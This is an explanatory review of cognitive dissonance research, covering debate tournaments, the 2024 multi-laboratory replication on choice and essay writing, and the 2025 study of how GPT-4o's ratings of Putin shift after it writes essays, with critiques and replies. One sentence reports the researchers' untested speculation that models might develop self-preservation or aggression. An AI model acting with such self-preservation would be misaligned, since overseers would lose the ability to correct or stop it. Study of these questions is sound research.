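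A single assignment seems to have a similar effect in classroom debates. In "Consider the Opposite" (1999), Budesheim and Lundquist reported that students who defended a position they had opposed tended to move towards it, while those who defended their own position tended to keep it. Some difference is expected, because students who already support a position have less room to move towards it.

### Whether debaters lose their convictions

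Greene and Hicks argue from the history of debating and from what its advocates wrote, without measuring students' convictions. The tournament data help somewhat, because the researchers asked debaters where they stood politically, from left to right. Before the debate, people whose politics matched the motion leaned towards it by 0.38 of a donation step more than others did, about four times the effect of the assigned side. The debaters had been debating for more than two years on average, and they still had political preferences that affected where they sent money.

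Political leanings also predicted factual beliefs, by 4.6 points. That figure is less informative because the researchers had classified motions as left or right according to which debaters believed the supporting facts at the start, so some political gap in factual beliefs was likely.

These results are evidence against the blunt claim that debaters have no convictions left. But the study had no earlier measurements and no comparison group of students who never debated, so it is unclear whether the same people felt more strongly before they took up debating. Greene and Hicks's own claim is harder to test, because a debater could support the same policies as before but care less about them, and a rating for or against a policy would not detect the change. To test it convincingly, researchers would have to follow students from before their first tournament and measure how much their opinions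 matter to them.

### Moderation and knowledge

After the debates, the gap between political opponents fell from 4.6 points to 1.4 in factual beliefs and from 0.38 of a step to 0.08 in donations. Random assignment pushed about as many people towards their own politics as away from them, so drift towards the assigned side does not explain the fall. Hearing both sides may have made opponents more alike, as defenders of debating hope. But the estimates are imprecise, and no group answered both surveys without debating, so we cannot tell how much of the fall the debates caused.

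Debaters in the online tournaments could think of an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side after debating, up from 2.8 before, but they did not become less confident in the side they had just argued.

Having a side to argue seems to have made people less accurate on questions of fact. The adjudicators' answers gave them a 69% chance of winning the accuracy prize, compared with about 65% for the debaters. Adjudicators may know more, but the comparison gives no sign that preparing a case for 15 minutes improves a person's judgement of the facts.

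Defenders such as Steiner and Panetta are thinking of debate that involves months of research, which these tournaments prohibit. Schueler and Larned's 2023 study of policy debate in Boston's public schools is closer to their claim. Debating raised students' English scores by 0.13 standard deviations, with gains mainly in analytical skills. This supports the view that debating teaches people to handle arguments. However, school tests do not measure opinions on policy, so the results cannot show whether the students also became more moderate.

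## The 39-laboratory replication of 2024

Debaters in the tournament study moved towards the sides they had been assigned by a draw. Since the 1960s, however, most dissonance theorists had held that arguing a position changes people's attitudes only if they feel free to refuse. The experiments behind this view rarely had more than about twenty students per group, so Vaidis and colleagues tested it again with several thousand people.

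### The 1983 experiment

Vaidis and colleagues chose to replicate an experiment by Croyle and Cooper, from the same article as their skin conductance measurements. Thirty students who opposed banning alcohol on campus took part. Ten wrote essays for the ban after the experimenter stressed that they could refuse, ten wrote for it without being told this, and ten freely wrote against it. Croyle and Cooper asked for the students' opinions one to three weeks before the essay and again straight after it.

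The students who had freely argued for the ban changed most, with a Cohen's d of 2.40, meaning that a randomly picked member of this group would have changed more than someone from the other groups about 19 times in 20. But the estimate is imprecise because each group had only ten people. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 1.40 to 3.37.

Vaidis and colleagues kept the measurements before and after the essay, but replaced the essay against the ban with their neutral task.

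### How the laboratories ran it

Reviewers approved the design, exclusion rules and main analyses before anyone collected data, so the researchers could not choose an analysis after seeing the results. The researchers calculated that 1,760 students would give them a 95% chance of detecting all the predicted differences, even if choice had an effect of only 0.20. The 39 laboratories, in 19 countries, recruited 4,898 students. Nearly all the laboratories used the tuition essay, but students in Bergen argued for harder exams and students in Tehran argued for classes at six in the morning.

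The students read their instructions on a screen. When the experimenter came over to ask whether a student in the high-choice conditions was willing to write, he did not know if the student had the tuition essay or the neutral one. He was not blind to the choice condition, though, because he had to offer the choice himself.

The researchers excluded 902 people, mainly because they had guessed the purpose of the study or did not expect to be at the same university the following year. They also excluded 112 people whose sessions had been disturbed, some of whom were already among the 902. They dropped a laboratory in Oman, where more than half of the students had refused to write the essay or had a disturbed session. That left 3,822 students, of whom about 2,700 had rated the policy both before and after writing.

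### What changed and what did not

Students offered a choice felt freer to decline the tuition essay, as intended. They rated their freedom to decline at 6.50 out of 9, compared with 4.44 for students whom the experimenter simply told to begin (d = 0.77, interval 0.69 to 0.84).

| Average rating | Essay for the policy, high choice | Essay for the policy, low choice | Neutral essay, high choice |
|---|---|---|---|
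| Freedom to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy before (1 to 9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support for the policy after (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change, students measured twice | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Students who were free to refuse ended with almost exactly the same attitude as students who were not. Both groups favoured the policy more than students who had written about something else. The next table gives these differences as Cohen's d, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

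| Measure | Effect of choice | Effect of writing for the policy rather than on a neutral subject |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude after the essay | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) | 0.26 (0.18 to 0.34) |
| Change in attitude | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.11) | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.41) |
| Attitude after, without students who ignored the instructions | 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.09) | 0.31 (0.23 to 0.40) |
| Change, without the same students | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.44) |
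| Average of four attitude questions after the essay | −0.03 (−0.11 to 0.04) | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.33) |

The intervals for the effect of choice are narrow and close to zero. Even the highest upper limit, 0.14, is below the 0.20 the researchers assumed when planning the study. Any effect of offering a choice in this procedure is too small for a laboratory with twenty students per group to detect.

The tuition essay had a real but modest effect. The neutral group also became about half a point more favourable, so the essay accounts for 0.53 points of the change. The average writer went from very strongly opposed to strongly opposed.

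The pattern held when the researchers analysed the data in other ways. Results did not differ significantly between laboratories, although the test came fairly close to significance (p = 0.07). Answering the tuition question weeks earlier did not detectably alter either effect, although Orne might have expected it to reveal the study's purpose.

Earlier researchers had usually applied the exclusion rule in the third and fourth rows. They discarded students who refused to write the essay or included arguments for their own side, sometimes about a fifth of a group. Vaidis and colleagues kept these students in their main analysis, reasoning that people with the strongest opinions are the most likely to defy the instructions and the least likely to change their minds. In their data, applying the rule removed 11% of the high-choice essay writers and 6% of the low-choice ones. The estimated effect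 of choice then moved slightly in the predicted direction, as one would expect if the rule favours the theory, but stayed close to zero.

### Why the older estimates were so much larger

Reviews of earlier research gave no reason to expect this result. Kenworthy and colleagues compared five kinds of dissonance experiment in *A trans-paradigm theoretical synthesis of cognitive dissonance theory* (2012). Vaidis and colleagues cite that review's average effect for induced compliance, d = 0.81, as the largest of the five. A 2014 review by Kim and colleagues estimated the average effect for induced compliance at d = 0.51.

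Small samples and selective publication can produce such averages from a weak effect or none. In their answer to critics, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, listed 104 earlier experiments that varied choice and used counter-attitudinal essays. The median experiment had 13.5 people per condition, the largest had 70, and nobody had registered an analysis plan in advance. With two groups of *n* people, the smallest observed effect that counts as statistically significant is

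$$d_{\min} = t_{\text{crit}}\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},$$

where *t*<sub>crit</sub> is the threshold for significance, about 2.06 for two groups of 13. That gives 2.06 × √(2/13), or 0.81. An experiment of typical size therefore either finds an effect of at least 0.81 or fails. If the true effect were 0.2, about 7 experiments in 100 would succeed, and each would overstate it at least fourfold. A reviewer who could read only the successes would conclude that the effect was large.

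The exact match with the average in the 2012 review is a coincidence, because reviewers combine studies of many sizes and designs. Some failures went unpublished, including most of the five that Helmreich and Collins mentioned in 1968.

However, unpublished failures are unlikely to be the whole explanation. With no true effect, a properly analyzed experiment gives a significant result in the predicted direction about once in forty attempts. If all 104 experiments were false positives, psychologists would have had to run about four thousand. They would have needed far fewer if they could drop uncooperative participants, choose among several attitude questions or stop recruiting when the results looked favorable. Alternatively, as several critics argued, choice may have mattered under the conditions of the older experiments, and the replication may have failed to recreate them.

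### Was low choice low enough?

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out in 2024 that students in the low-choice condition still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. If these students felt fairly free, they should have experienced dissonance too, and their attitudes would be expected to change about as much as the high-choice group's. This is plausible because modern consent procedures tell all volunteers that they may leave.

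Sleegers and colleagues checked the objection against 61 earlier studies that had reported felt choice. The replication's low-choice rating was higher than in most of them. But nine studies had reported even higher ratings, and researchers had still interpreted those results as support for dissonance theory.

How much the objection explains depends on how choice affects dissonance. If dissonance grows steadily with felt freedom, a two-point difference in felt freedom should have produced some difference in attitude. If felt freedom only needs to pass some threshold, most of the low-choice students may already have passed it. Dissonance theorists have proposed both versions and never settled which is right. An experiment with three or four levels of choice, including one that leaves people feeling they have none, could settle it.

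### The reanalysis of felt choice

*From the illusion of choice to actual control* (Pauer, Linne and Erb, 2024) reanalyses the data using students' own ratings of how free they had felt instead of their assigned groups. Among students who wrote the tuition essay, only those who reported high freedom shifted their attitudes toward the position they had argued. The paper interprets this as support for the original theory. A separate reanalysis by David Lishner also found that students who felt freer changed more.

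This is weaker evidence than the comparison between the assigned groups, because students were randomly assigned to be offered a choice but not to feel free. A student who strongly opposes the fee rise may feel pressured by the request and also keep his opinion, in which case the strength of that opinion would explain both ratings. Sleegers and colleagues add that people who generally feel in control of their lives may find it easier to change their opinions. A third explanation is possible because students rated the policy before they rated their freedom. Those who had come to see the fee rise more favorably might then have remembered writing the essay willingly.

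The experiment also limits how much of the correlation can be causal. The offer raised felt freedom by 2.06 points, and the upper end of the interval for change in attitude corresponds to about 0.2 points on the 9-point scale. If the offer affected attitudes only by making students feel freer, and each extra point of felt freedom had the same effect, then each point changed attitudes by at most about 0.1 points. The second assumption would be wrong if felt freedom affected attitudes only above some threshold.

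Pauer and colleagues also found that, among students who wrote the neutral essay, those who felt freer became less favourable to the policy. Dissonance theory does not explain this result.

### Masks, nerves and long essays

The Harmon-Joneses offered several other reasons for the failure. Most laboratories ran the study during the COVID-19 pandemic, so students might have blamed their tension on masks and distancing, much as Zanna and Cooper's students blamed a pill. An experimenter in a training video seemed nervous, which could have had the same effect. They also thought the essays were too long and the short task beforehand might have made the essay seem less important.

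Sleegers and colleagues replied that if students had blamed their discomfort on the pandemic, this should also have removed the effect of the essay. That follows only if the essay worked through dissonance. If the students were persuaded by their own arguments, masks could have removed the dissonance without undoing the persuasion. Sleegers and colleagues' answer on length is stronger, since students wrote at most three short arguments in five minutes. And if a brief unrelated task can remove the effect of choice, that effect can rarely occur outside a laboratory.

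In March 2026 the Harmon-Joneses raised a different complaint in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, a Psychology Today article reposted by QOSHE. They wrote that only one of the two experiments in Croyle and Cooper's 1983 article had shown the attitude change, which made it an odd choice for a replication. That point is fair, though it is also a reason to doubt the older evidence. They also suggested that researchers who expect a null result can produce one without meaning to. The experimenters knew which students they were offering a choice, so their expectations could have affected that comparison. But the offer clearly changed how free students felt, and the replication team included people with a long record in dissonance research, among them Jeff Stone, who had worked on the hypocrisy experiments with Aronson.

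The replies and reanalyses all rely on the 2024 data, so none of them is an independent test of the effect of choice. The same is true of a planned study, *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, which will test whether the effects are stronger in individualistic countries.

### If arguing matters and the offer of choice does not

Sleegers said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the effect of the essay tends to support the core of dissonance theory, but it does so only if inconsistency caused the change. Festinger's original theory does not require choice, but even there, an order to write the essay should reduce dissonance somewhat because it gives people a reason to write. A defender of the theory has to add that "please begin" is too weak a reason to make a measurable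 difference.

The discomfort ratings only partly support this account. Students who wrote for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the neutral group, as the theory predicts. Within the high-choice essay group, however, those who reported more discomfort ended up less favourable to the policy. Students who had already changed their minds may have remembered the writing as easier, which would fit Elliot and Devine's finding that discomfort subsides after attitudes change. A simpler possibility is that firm opponents disliked the task and stayed opposed. None of the models in the 2012 review supported discomfort as the link between inconsistency and attitude change, although guilt predicted the size of the effects.

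People can feel uneasy and still infer their attitude from what they wrote, so the discomfort need not count against Bem's self-perception theory, although Vaidis and colleagues thought it did. The lack of a choice effect is a bigger problem for the theory, because an essay written on instruction should reveal little about its writer. The theory can accommodate the result only if people largely ignore the instruction when they interpret their own behaviour. The lack of a choice effect is also a problem for accounts that depend on personal responsibility for the essay.

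Biased scanning can explain the results without any such change. Both essay groups spent a few minutes looking for reasons to raise fees, while the neutral group did not, and being offered a choice gave participants no additional reasons to support an increase.

Demand characteristics could also explain the result, since the essay could suggest the expected rating whether or not a student chose to write it. Removing students who guessed the study's purpose does not rule this out, because people can respond to a cue without working out the hypothesis. No group read someone else's case for the fee rise, so the design cannot separate the effect of inventing arguments from the effect of considering them.

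The data allow a partial test of biased scanning. Raters scored how persuasive each essay was, and Vaidis and colleagues left those scores for later analyses. If students persuaded themselves with their own arguments, those who wrote more persuasive essays should have shifted their opinions further toward the assigned side, even among students who began with the same opinion.

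## The 2025 study of GPT-4o's ratings of Vladimir Putin

Students in the 39-laboratory replication moved towards the position they had argued whether or not the experimenter offered them a choice. Lehr and colleagues began testing GPT-4o with an adapted version of the same method in October 2024 and published the results in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2025. The model's ratings of Putin also moved towards the position of the essay it had just written, but they moved further when the prompt offered a choice. Eddie Harmon-Jones, a critic of the replication, was one of the paper's five authors. Between the January 2025 preprint and the published article, "cognitive consistency" in the title became "cognitive dissonance". The figures here come from the preprint and its supplement.

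### One conversation, step by step

The researchers began each conversation by asking GPT-4o for an essay of about 600 words, supposedly as material for a future experiment. When they wanted a favourable essay but were offering a choice, they wrote, "You can freely choose which type of essay to write," and added that they already had a few anti-Putin essays and needed more pro-Putin ones. For a hostile essay, they swapped "anti-Putin" and "pro-Putin". The control essay was about the normal distribution, or bell curve.

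To guard against demand characteristics, the researchers announced an "unrelated task" after the essay. They told the model not to base its answers on the earlier task and to give its "true perceptions" of Putin.

Four questions followed, each with a scale from 1 to 7 and a neutral midpoint of 4:

- how good a leader Putin is overall
- how positive or negative he is for Russia
- how effective his economic policies have been
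- how visionary or short-sighted he is

The researchers asked one question, then used ChatGPT's editing feature to replace it with the next. Each answer therefore came from a separate branch of the conversation that contained the essay but none of the other ratings.

Lehr and colleagues used ChatGPT's web interface with its memory feature turned off. Ratings had seemed to differ between accounts and from day to day, perhaps because OpenAI was running several versions of the model at once, so the researchers always collected one conversation per condition from the same account on the same day. If the model refused part of the task, such as writing the essay, they discarded the conversation and ran it again. The choice was therefore only nominal, as it is for most human participants. Discarding refusals can distort a comparison, but the researchers describe them as extremely rare in the web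 interface.

GPT-4o's ratings in words sometimes didn't match its ratings in numbers. For example, it might call Putin a "slightly to somewhat bad" leader, which corresponds to 2.5, and then give him 3.5. The researchers had not planned for this, so they scored the words and numbers separately and averaged the two scores. They then combined the answers to the four questions into one score with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all the conversations in a study. The main results are in standard deviations.

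### Study 1: the essay moves the ratings

The first study had 150 conversations, 50 for each kind of essay, and all of them used the choice wording. The average score was 1.04 after a favourable essay, 0.00 after the control essay and −1.03 after a hostile one. The differences from the control group correspond to a Cohen's d of 2.16 for favourable essays and 1.80 for hostile ones. On the leadership question, the averages were 4.71, 3.91 and 3.17, in the same order.

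Lehr and colleagues accepted that this could be a context window effect, in which the essay's tone carried over into the ratings. They reasoned that such an effect should be the same size whether the model was given a choice or an order, so they designed the second study to compare the two.

### Study 2: choice against orders

The second study had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. The researchers registered their plan the day before they began. Half of the conversations used the choice wording again. In the other half, the researchers wrote, "In this task, you must write a pro-Putin essay", and ended with "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin". They used equivalent wording for the hostile and control essays.

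The two requests for a Putin essay differ in more than whether the researchers offered GPT-4o a choice. When they offered a choice, they asked for a case that Putin was "either a good or a bad leader" and mentioned essays on both sides. When they ordered an essay, they asked for one side only.

| | No choice | Choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after the favourable essay | 0.846 | 1.241 | +0.395 |
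| Score after the control essay | −0.100 | 0.005 | +0.105 |
| Score after the hostile essay | −0.913 | −1.081 | −0.168 |
| Favourable essay minus control | +0.946 | +1.236 | +0.290 |
| Hostile essay minus control | −0.813 | −1.086 | −0.273 |

The last two rows show that most of the shift appeared without any offer of choice. An ordered favourable essay moved the score by 0.946 units and a "chosen" one by 1.236, so the ordered essay produced 77% of the shift. For the hostile essay the figure is 75%. The difference between chosen and ordered essays is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 for favourable essays and p = 0.005 for hostile ones).

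In a comparison of only the essay groups, choice seems to matter for favourable essays but hardly at all for hostile ones. The choice wording raised the score by 0.395 units (d = 0.98) with a favourable essay and lowered it by only 0.168 units (d = 0.25) with a hostile one.

But scores after the essay on statistics were also 0.105 units higher with the choice wording. If the wording raised scores by that much whatever the topic, it added to the upward shift after praise and offset part of the downward shift after criticism. Removing its effect leaves an upward shift of 0.395 − 0.105 = 0.290 and a downward shift of 0.168 + 0.105 = 0.273, which are nearly equal. The d values further exaggerate the difference between the two shifts, because scores varied more after hostile essays than after favourable ones (standard deviations of about 0.67 and 0.40).

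The correction depends on a rise in the control group that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). If the rise is real, it is a problem for a dissonance account, which doesn't explain why freedom in writing about the bell curve should improve a rating of Putin.

### How large the shifts are in points

Averaged over the four questions, writing a favourable essay raised GPT-4o's ratings of Putin by 0.59 points on a 7-point scale when the model was told to write it, and by 0.79 points when it was offered a choice. Writing a hostile essay lowered the ratings by 0.45 and 0.60 points respectively. The choice wording therefore increased the effect by 0.15 to 0.20 points.

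In *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, a Harvard news article, Lehr calls the effects enormous in statistical terms and says that 600 words rarely change people's ratings of a public figure this much. The article reports differences of 1.5 points on leadership and 2 points on Putin's impact on Russia. These are differences between the two essay groups in the choice condition, so each combines an upward shift in one group with a downward shift in the other.

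The d values are also large because GPT-4o's answers varied little. On the leadership question, ordering the model to write a favourable essay raised its average rating by 0.51 points, with a d of 1.13. In the 39-laboratory replication, a shift of 0.53 points on a 9-point scale gave a d of only 0.31, because the students' answers varied far more. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin's impact on Russia shifted further, by 0.98 points when the model was ordered to write the essay and 1.52 when it was given a choice.

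### Which essay ran against the model's view

Whether either essay was counter-attitudinal depends on GPT-4o's starting view of Putin. That view has to come from the control conversations, in which GPT-4o had written only about statistics. Each cell of the table gives the average rating without choice, then the average with choice.

| Question | Control essay | Favourable essay | Hostile essay |
|---|---|---|---|
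| Overall leadership | 3.72 / 3.83 | 4.22 / 4.55 | 3.24 / 3.10 |
| Impact on Russia | 2.84 / 2.85 | 3.82 / 4.37 | 2.28 / 2.29 |
| Economic policies | 4.33 / 4.35 | 5.13 / 5.18 | 4.19 / 3.92 |
| Vision | 5.11 / 5.18 | 5.19 / 5.27 | 4.48 / 4.50 |
| Average | 4.00 / 4.05 | 4.59 / 4.84 | 3.55 / 3.45 |

GPT-4o's average rating of Putin in the control condition was almost exactly neutral, so neither essay went against its overall view. However, the favourable essay went against its negative rating of his impact on Russia and its slightly negative rating of his leadership. The hostile essay went against its positive rating of his vision and its slightly positive rating of his economic policies.

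The ratings also moved when the essay agreed with the model's initial view. The hostile essay lowered an already negative rating of Putin's impact by more than half a point. The favourable essay raised an already mildly positive rating of his economic policies by 0.8 points. Festinger's theory predicts little change in people who write what they already think, whereas a general tendency to shift towards the essay's position would produce changes like these.

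The effect of choice fits dissonance theory somewhat better. The two essays and four questions allow eight comparisons. Choice significantly enlarged the shift in three of the four where the essay opposed the starting rating, but in only one of the four where they agreed, for the hostile essay and leadership. But eight comparisons are few, and the leadership rating began very close to neutral. There was also sometimes little room for a larger shift where the essay and rating already agreed. For example, the rating of Putin's vision rose by only about 0.1 points after the favourable essay with either wording.

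### Were the chosen essays better?

Perhaps GPT-4o wrote more persuasive essays when it had a choice, and those essays then moved its ratings further. To test this, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5, an Anthropic model, rate all 600 Putin essays from Study 2 on how good a leader the writer seemed to think Putin was, how positive and clear the essay was, and how satisfying it would be to a reader who shared the writer's views. They had first planned to ask how persuasive each essay was, but dropped the question because Claude gave lower marks the more an essay praised Putin.

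The differences were small, with essays in both directions slightly more positive about Putin when GPT-4o had a choice. Favourable essays scored 6.41 for positivity with a choice and 6.28 without, and hostile ones scored 1.14 and 1.04. This counts against the rival explanation on the hostile side, where the milder essays preceded the harsher ratings. When the researchers adjusted for all four measures, the extra gap under choice between ratings after favourable and hostile essays shrank only from 0.563 to 0.528 units.

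The check is limited because nearly every essay scored close to 7 for clarity, so that measure could explain very little. Essays can also differ in ways the four questions don't measure, such as whether the writer presents the case as a personal opinion or as one side of a debate.

### Twelve pilots, including Xi and el-Sisi

The supplement describes twelve smaller studies that preceded the main ones. In all twelve, the essay affected the ratings in at least some conditions. The effect of choice was less consistent. Seven studies found a significant effect, two found a trend, and three found no clear effect.

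Three of the pilots concerned other leaders, and the table gives their shifts in points on the leadership question, relative to the control essay.

| Pilot | Favourable essay: no choice / choice | Hostile essay: no choice / choice |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, first version | +0.33 / +0.30 | −1.85 / −2.05 |
| Xi Jinping, choice acknowledged | +0.10 / +0.55 | −0.93 / −1.40 |
| Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, choice acknowledged | +0.17 / +1.00 | −1.83 / −1.67 |

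The first Xi pilot had 20 conversations per condition and found no significant effect of choice. GPT-4o rated Xi at about 5.1 in the control conversations, so the hostile essay contradicted its view more clearly than either Putin essay did. That essay lowered the rating by almost two points even when GPT-4o had no choice about writing it. This pilot did not yet include the instruction to ignore the essay.

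In the second Xi pilot, between the essay and the rating, the researchers asked the model to agree, in at most ten words, that it had or had not freely chosen to write the essay. Choice now made a significant difference for both favorable and hostile essays. But hostile essays shifted the ratings less than before in both conditions, and the difference arose because the shift shrank more when the model was ordered to write. The acknowledgment may have weakened the influence of ordered essays rather than strengthened the influence of chosen ones.

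The pilot on el-Sisi, Egypt's president, always included this extra step and had 10 to 15 conversations per condition. Choice increased the effect of praise but not of criticism. The studies on Xi and el-Sisi were small pilots run before the main studies, and the one closest to the final procedure did not show the choice effect, although Harvard's article describes both as replications that confirmed the result.

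Two later pilots on Putin led to the final wording. Without the instruction to ignore the essay, the effect of choice fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). With the instruction, it was significant (p = 0.001), and Lehr and colleagues used that version in the main study. They suspected that, without the instruction, the model had adjusted its answers to please when it was given no choice, which hid part of the difference. Each pilot had only 20 conversations per condition, and the researchers did not test whether the two results differed.

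It is acceptable to refine a procedure this way and then test it on 900 new conversations. Study 2 is good evidence that the effect was real for GPT-4o with these prompts in the autumn of 2024, but the pilots suggest that other wordings might produce a smaller effect or none. The researchers wrote that the effect took "some experimental finesse to elicit".

The last pilot used OpenAI's API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model. In all 20 conversations where the model had been ordered to write a control essay, it refused to answer at least one question about Putin, so the main studies used the website instead. When the researchers asked the model to acknowledge its choice, it often replied that it had not had one. They conceded that this was partly correct.

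### Kernels of selfhood

Lehr and colleagues write that choice matters in people because the person asks what the act implies about "me" or "my attitude", and that every major theory of these effects assumes some kind of self. Because GPT-4o's ratings also depended on choice, they conclude that the model has "kernels" of a human-like drive towards consistency and some functional equivalent of a sense of self, at least as a point of reference for processing information.

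The researchers write that their results do not indicate that GPT-4o is conscious, has free will or experiences dissonance as people do. They think the model most likely mimics human patterns it has absorbed from language. Lehr told Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds*, that these models would not feel hurt by an insult. He also said that nobody knows the mechanism, which is hard to study because OpenAI discloses so little.

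The researchers consider the finding important for AI safety because a model's behaviour can do harm even if the model is not conscious. They argue that if one model developed a drive for consistency that its makers never intended, others might develop self-preservation or aggression, though the experiments do not test for either.

The conclusion about selfhood assumes that only something with a self-like point of reference would respond to being offered a choice. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) reject that inference in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, and Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) defend their interpretation in *Reply to Cummins et al*. The comparison with people is also less secure than it seemed, because GPT-4o's response to choice was closer to what dissonance theory predicts for people than to how students responded in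 the 2024 replication.

Banaji goes further in Harvard's article, saying that the shift was larger when GPT "believed" it had chosen freely. Study 2 did not measure whether the model believed this. Lehr and colleagues asked the model about its choice only in some of the pilots. In the main study, "choice" refers to the wording of the prompt.

### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Lehr told Dolan he did not know whether other models would show the same effects. Cummins and colleagues repeated Study 1 in three variations and again found that ratings shifted in the direction of the essay. They did not vary choice, and they do not name their model. A brief search in December 2026 found no rerun of either study on a model released in 2025 or 2026.

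In simulations published in 2026, Matyas and colleagues used Gemma 2, a Google model also from 2024, to play participants in three classic experiments, including Festinger and Carlsmith's dull task. The plain model's attitude did not change in any of them. It changed only when the researchers made the model work through a series of questions based on one of the theories, and they had to adjust the scenes by hand to get stable results. None of the simulated participants wrote a persuasive essay, so the results do not contradict the GPT-4o study, but they suggest that a language model will not show attitude change in every experiment that produces it in people.

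## Essay content, authorship or choice: what moves a model's answer

About three quarters of the shift in GPT-4o's ratings of Putin appeared even when Lehr and colleagues ordered the model to write the essay. The rest depended on wording that offered it a choice. The larger part might come from having a one-sided essay in the context window, whoever wrote it. The simplest way to test this is to give the model an essay by someone else.

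### An essay from the user

In an August 2025 letter to the journal that had published the study, Cummins and colleagues reported reusing the original prompts while varying the essay's side and author. The model either wrote the essay or received it in the user's message. They ran the comparison on the chat website, then through the API, and finally with the whole exchange in one message, where tags marked the essay as the model's or the user's. Each time, ratings of Putin moved towards the essay's position, regardless of its author.

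An essay can therefore move a model's ratings even if the model didn't write it, and the result of the first GPT-4o study can be explained without self-persuasion. Lehr and colleagues had already conceded this about that study taken alone. But a shift regardless of who wrote the essay leaves open whether the model's own essay has an extra effect. Janis and King tested for such an effect in people by comparing speakers with silent listeners.

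In their letter, Cummins and colleagues also argue on conceptual grounds that a "context window effect" cannot be a rival to any other explanation, because everything a model writes depends on its context window. Lehr and colleagues had used the term more narrowly, for a carry-over of tone that should not depend on choice. Each side is right on its own definition. The offer of a choice is in the context window along with the essay, and a model can respond to it as it responds to any other words, but this does not explain which words matter or why.

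Cummins and colleagues add that trivial changes to a prompt can alter a model's output dramatically, and they see no evidence that the choice effect is anything more. With the control group taken into account, the choice wording raised ratings after praise and lowered them after criticism by nearly the same amount, which counts against an arbitrary quirk. However, the main study used only one way of offering a choice and one of refusing it, and a quirk that strengthened the influence of whichever essay followed would produce the same symmetry.

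In the abstract of their reply, Lehr and colleagues reject the charge of anthropomorphism because they had called the effect mimicry and denied that it indicates sentience. They also say that new data "invalidate" the critics' evidentiary claim, but the abstract does not describe the data. They could answer the criticism directly by showing that GPT-4o's position shifts more after it writes an essay than after a user gives it the same essay.

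Of the two original experiments, only the one by Lehr and colleagues varied choice, and in it the model wrote every essay. Cummins and colleagues varied the essay's author instead, so their results cannot explain why the ratings in the Lehr experiment moved further when the prompt offered a choice.

### What else the choice prompt changed

The larger shift after the choice prompt might come from the offer of a choice, from the added remark that the researchers needed more essays of one kind, or from leaving out the "I insist" used in the order.

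In the control conversations, the choice prompt told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which type of essay about the normal distribution to write, but did not mention that one type would be more useful. Subtracting the control group's ratings therefore removes the general effect of being offered a choice, but not any effect of the stated need.

The simple explanation that the ratings merely followed the tone of the words in the request doesn't fit the results well. If it were right, the order to write a favourable essay should have produced the larger shift, because it used only favourable terms after its opening sentences. The corresponding choice prompt also mentioned "anti-Putin" essays and the option of calling Putin a bad leader, yet it was followed by higher ratings.

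A tendency to agree with the user also predicts the wrong result. Lehr and colleagues had worried that asking for a favourable essay would suggest that they themselves liked Putin. An insistent demand suggests this more strongly than a request for an essay to balance a collection, so a model that tends to agree with the user should shift further after the demand. But insistence might also make a model more guarded, in which case the demand would have reduced the shift, rather than the choice increasing it.

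Researchers could narrow this down with a few more prompts. They could order the essay and give the same reason ("we have enough essays against him"), or order it without insisting. They could also offer a choice without stating a need, but GPT-4o might then nearly always pick the same side, and the essays it chose to write would no longer be comparable with those it was ordered to write.

### A pattern learned from psychology

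In Harvard's article, Banaji says that a machine "should not care" whether it followed an instruction or chose freely. But a model can learn this distinction from human writing in at least two ways. People often treat a voluntary act as a sign of what someone thinks, as Bem's observers did, and they write accordingly. Textbooks, lecture notes and articles also describe dissonance experiments, usually reporting that people changed their attitudes after writing an essay only if they had chosen freely to write it. When a request follows the script of those experiments, a model could continue with the usual result.

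Lehr says in the same article that dissonance "isn't known to be embedded in language" in the way that biases about social groups are. That may be true of everyday language, but the published dissonance experiments are also text that a model could learn from. According to the preprint itself, anything a language model acquires must be at least partly rooted in its training text.

The 39-laboratory replication found no effect of choice in people. This makes it more plausible that a model showing the effect learned it from published accounts, which usually report it. The replication doesn't prove this, because a general tendency to treat voluntary acts as meaningful would produce the same ratings.

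Matyas and colleagues provide some evidence against the explanation that models repeat textbook results. They had Gemma 2 play participants in a close copy of Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, with the payments raised to $5 and $200. This is the best-known dissonance experiment, so a model that repeats textbook results should reproduce its findings. The table gives average ratings of how enjoyable the task was, from −5 to +5, with 50 simulated participants in each condition.

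| | No lie | Small payment | Large payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford students, 1959 | −0.45 | 1.35 | −0.05 |
| Gemma 2 alone | 0.40 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| With steps based on Festinger | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| With steps based on Aronson | −0.81 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| With steps based on Bem | −0.46 | 0.94 | −0.02 |

Gemma 2 on its own did not rate the task higher after the smaller payment. Matyas and colleagues conclude that the plain model showed no attitude change, but this is true only of the effect of payment. Its ratings were 0.75 and 0.93 points higher after agreeing to praise the task than in the control condition, differences of about four and five standard errors. As in the larger part of the GPT-4o result, text in favour of something raised the rating. The circumstances in which the character had agreed to it made no clear difference. But Gemma 2 is a small model and was playing a character,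 so GPT-4o could still have absorbed a pattern that Gemma 2 had not.

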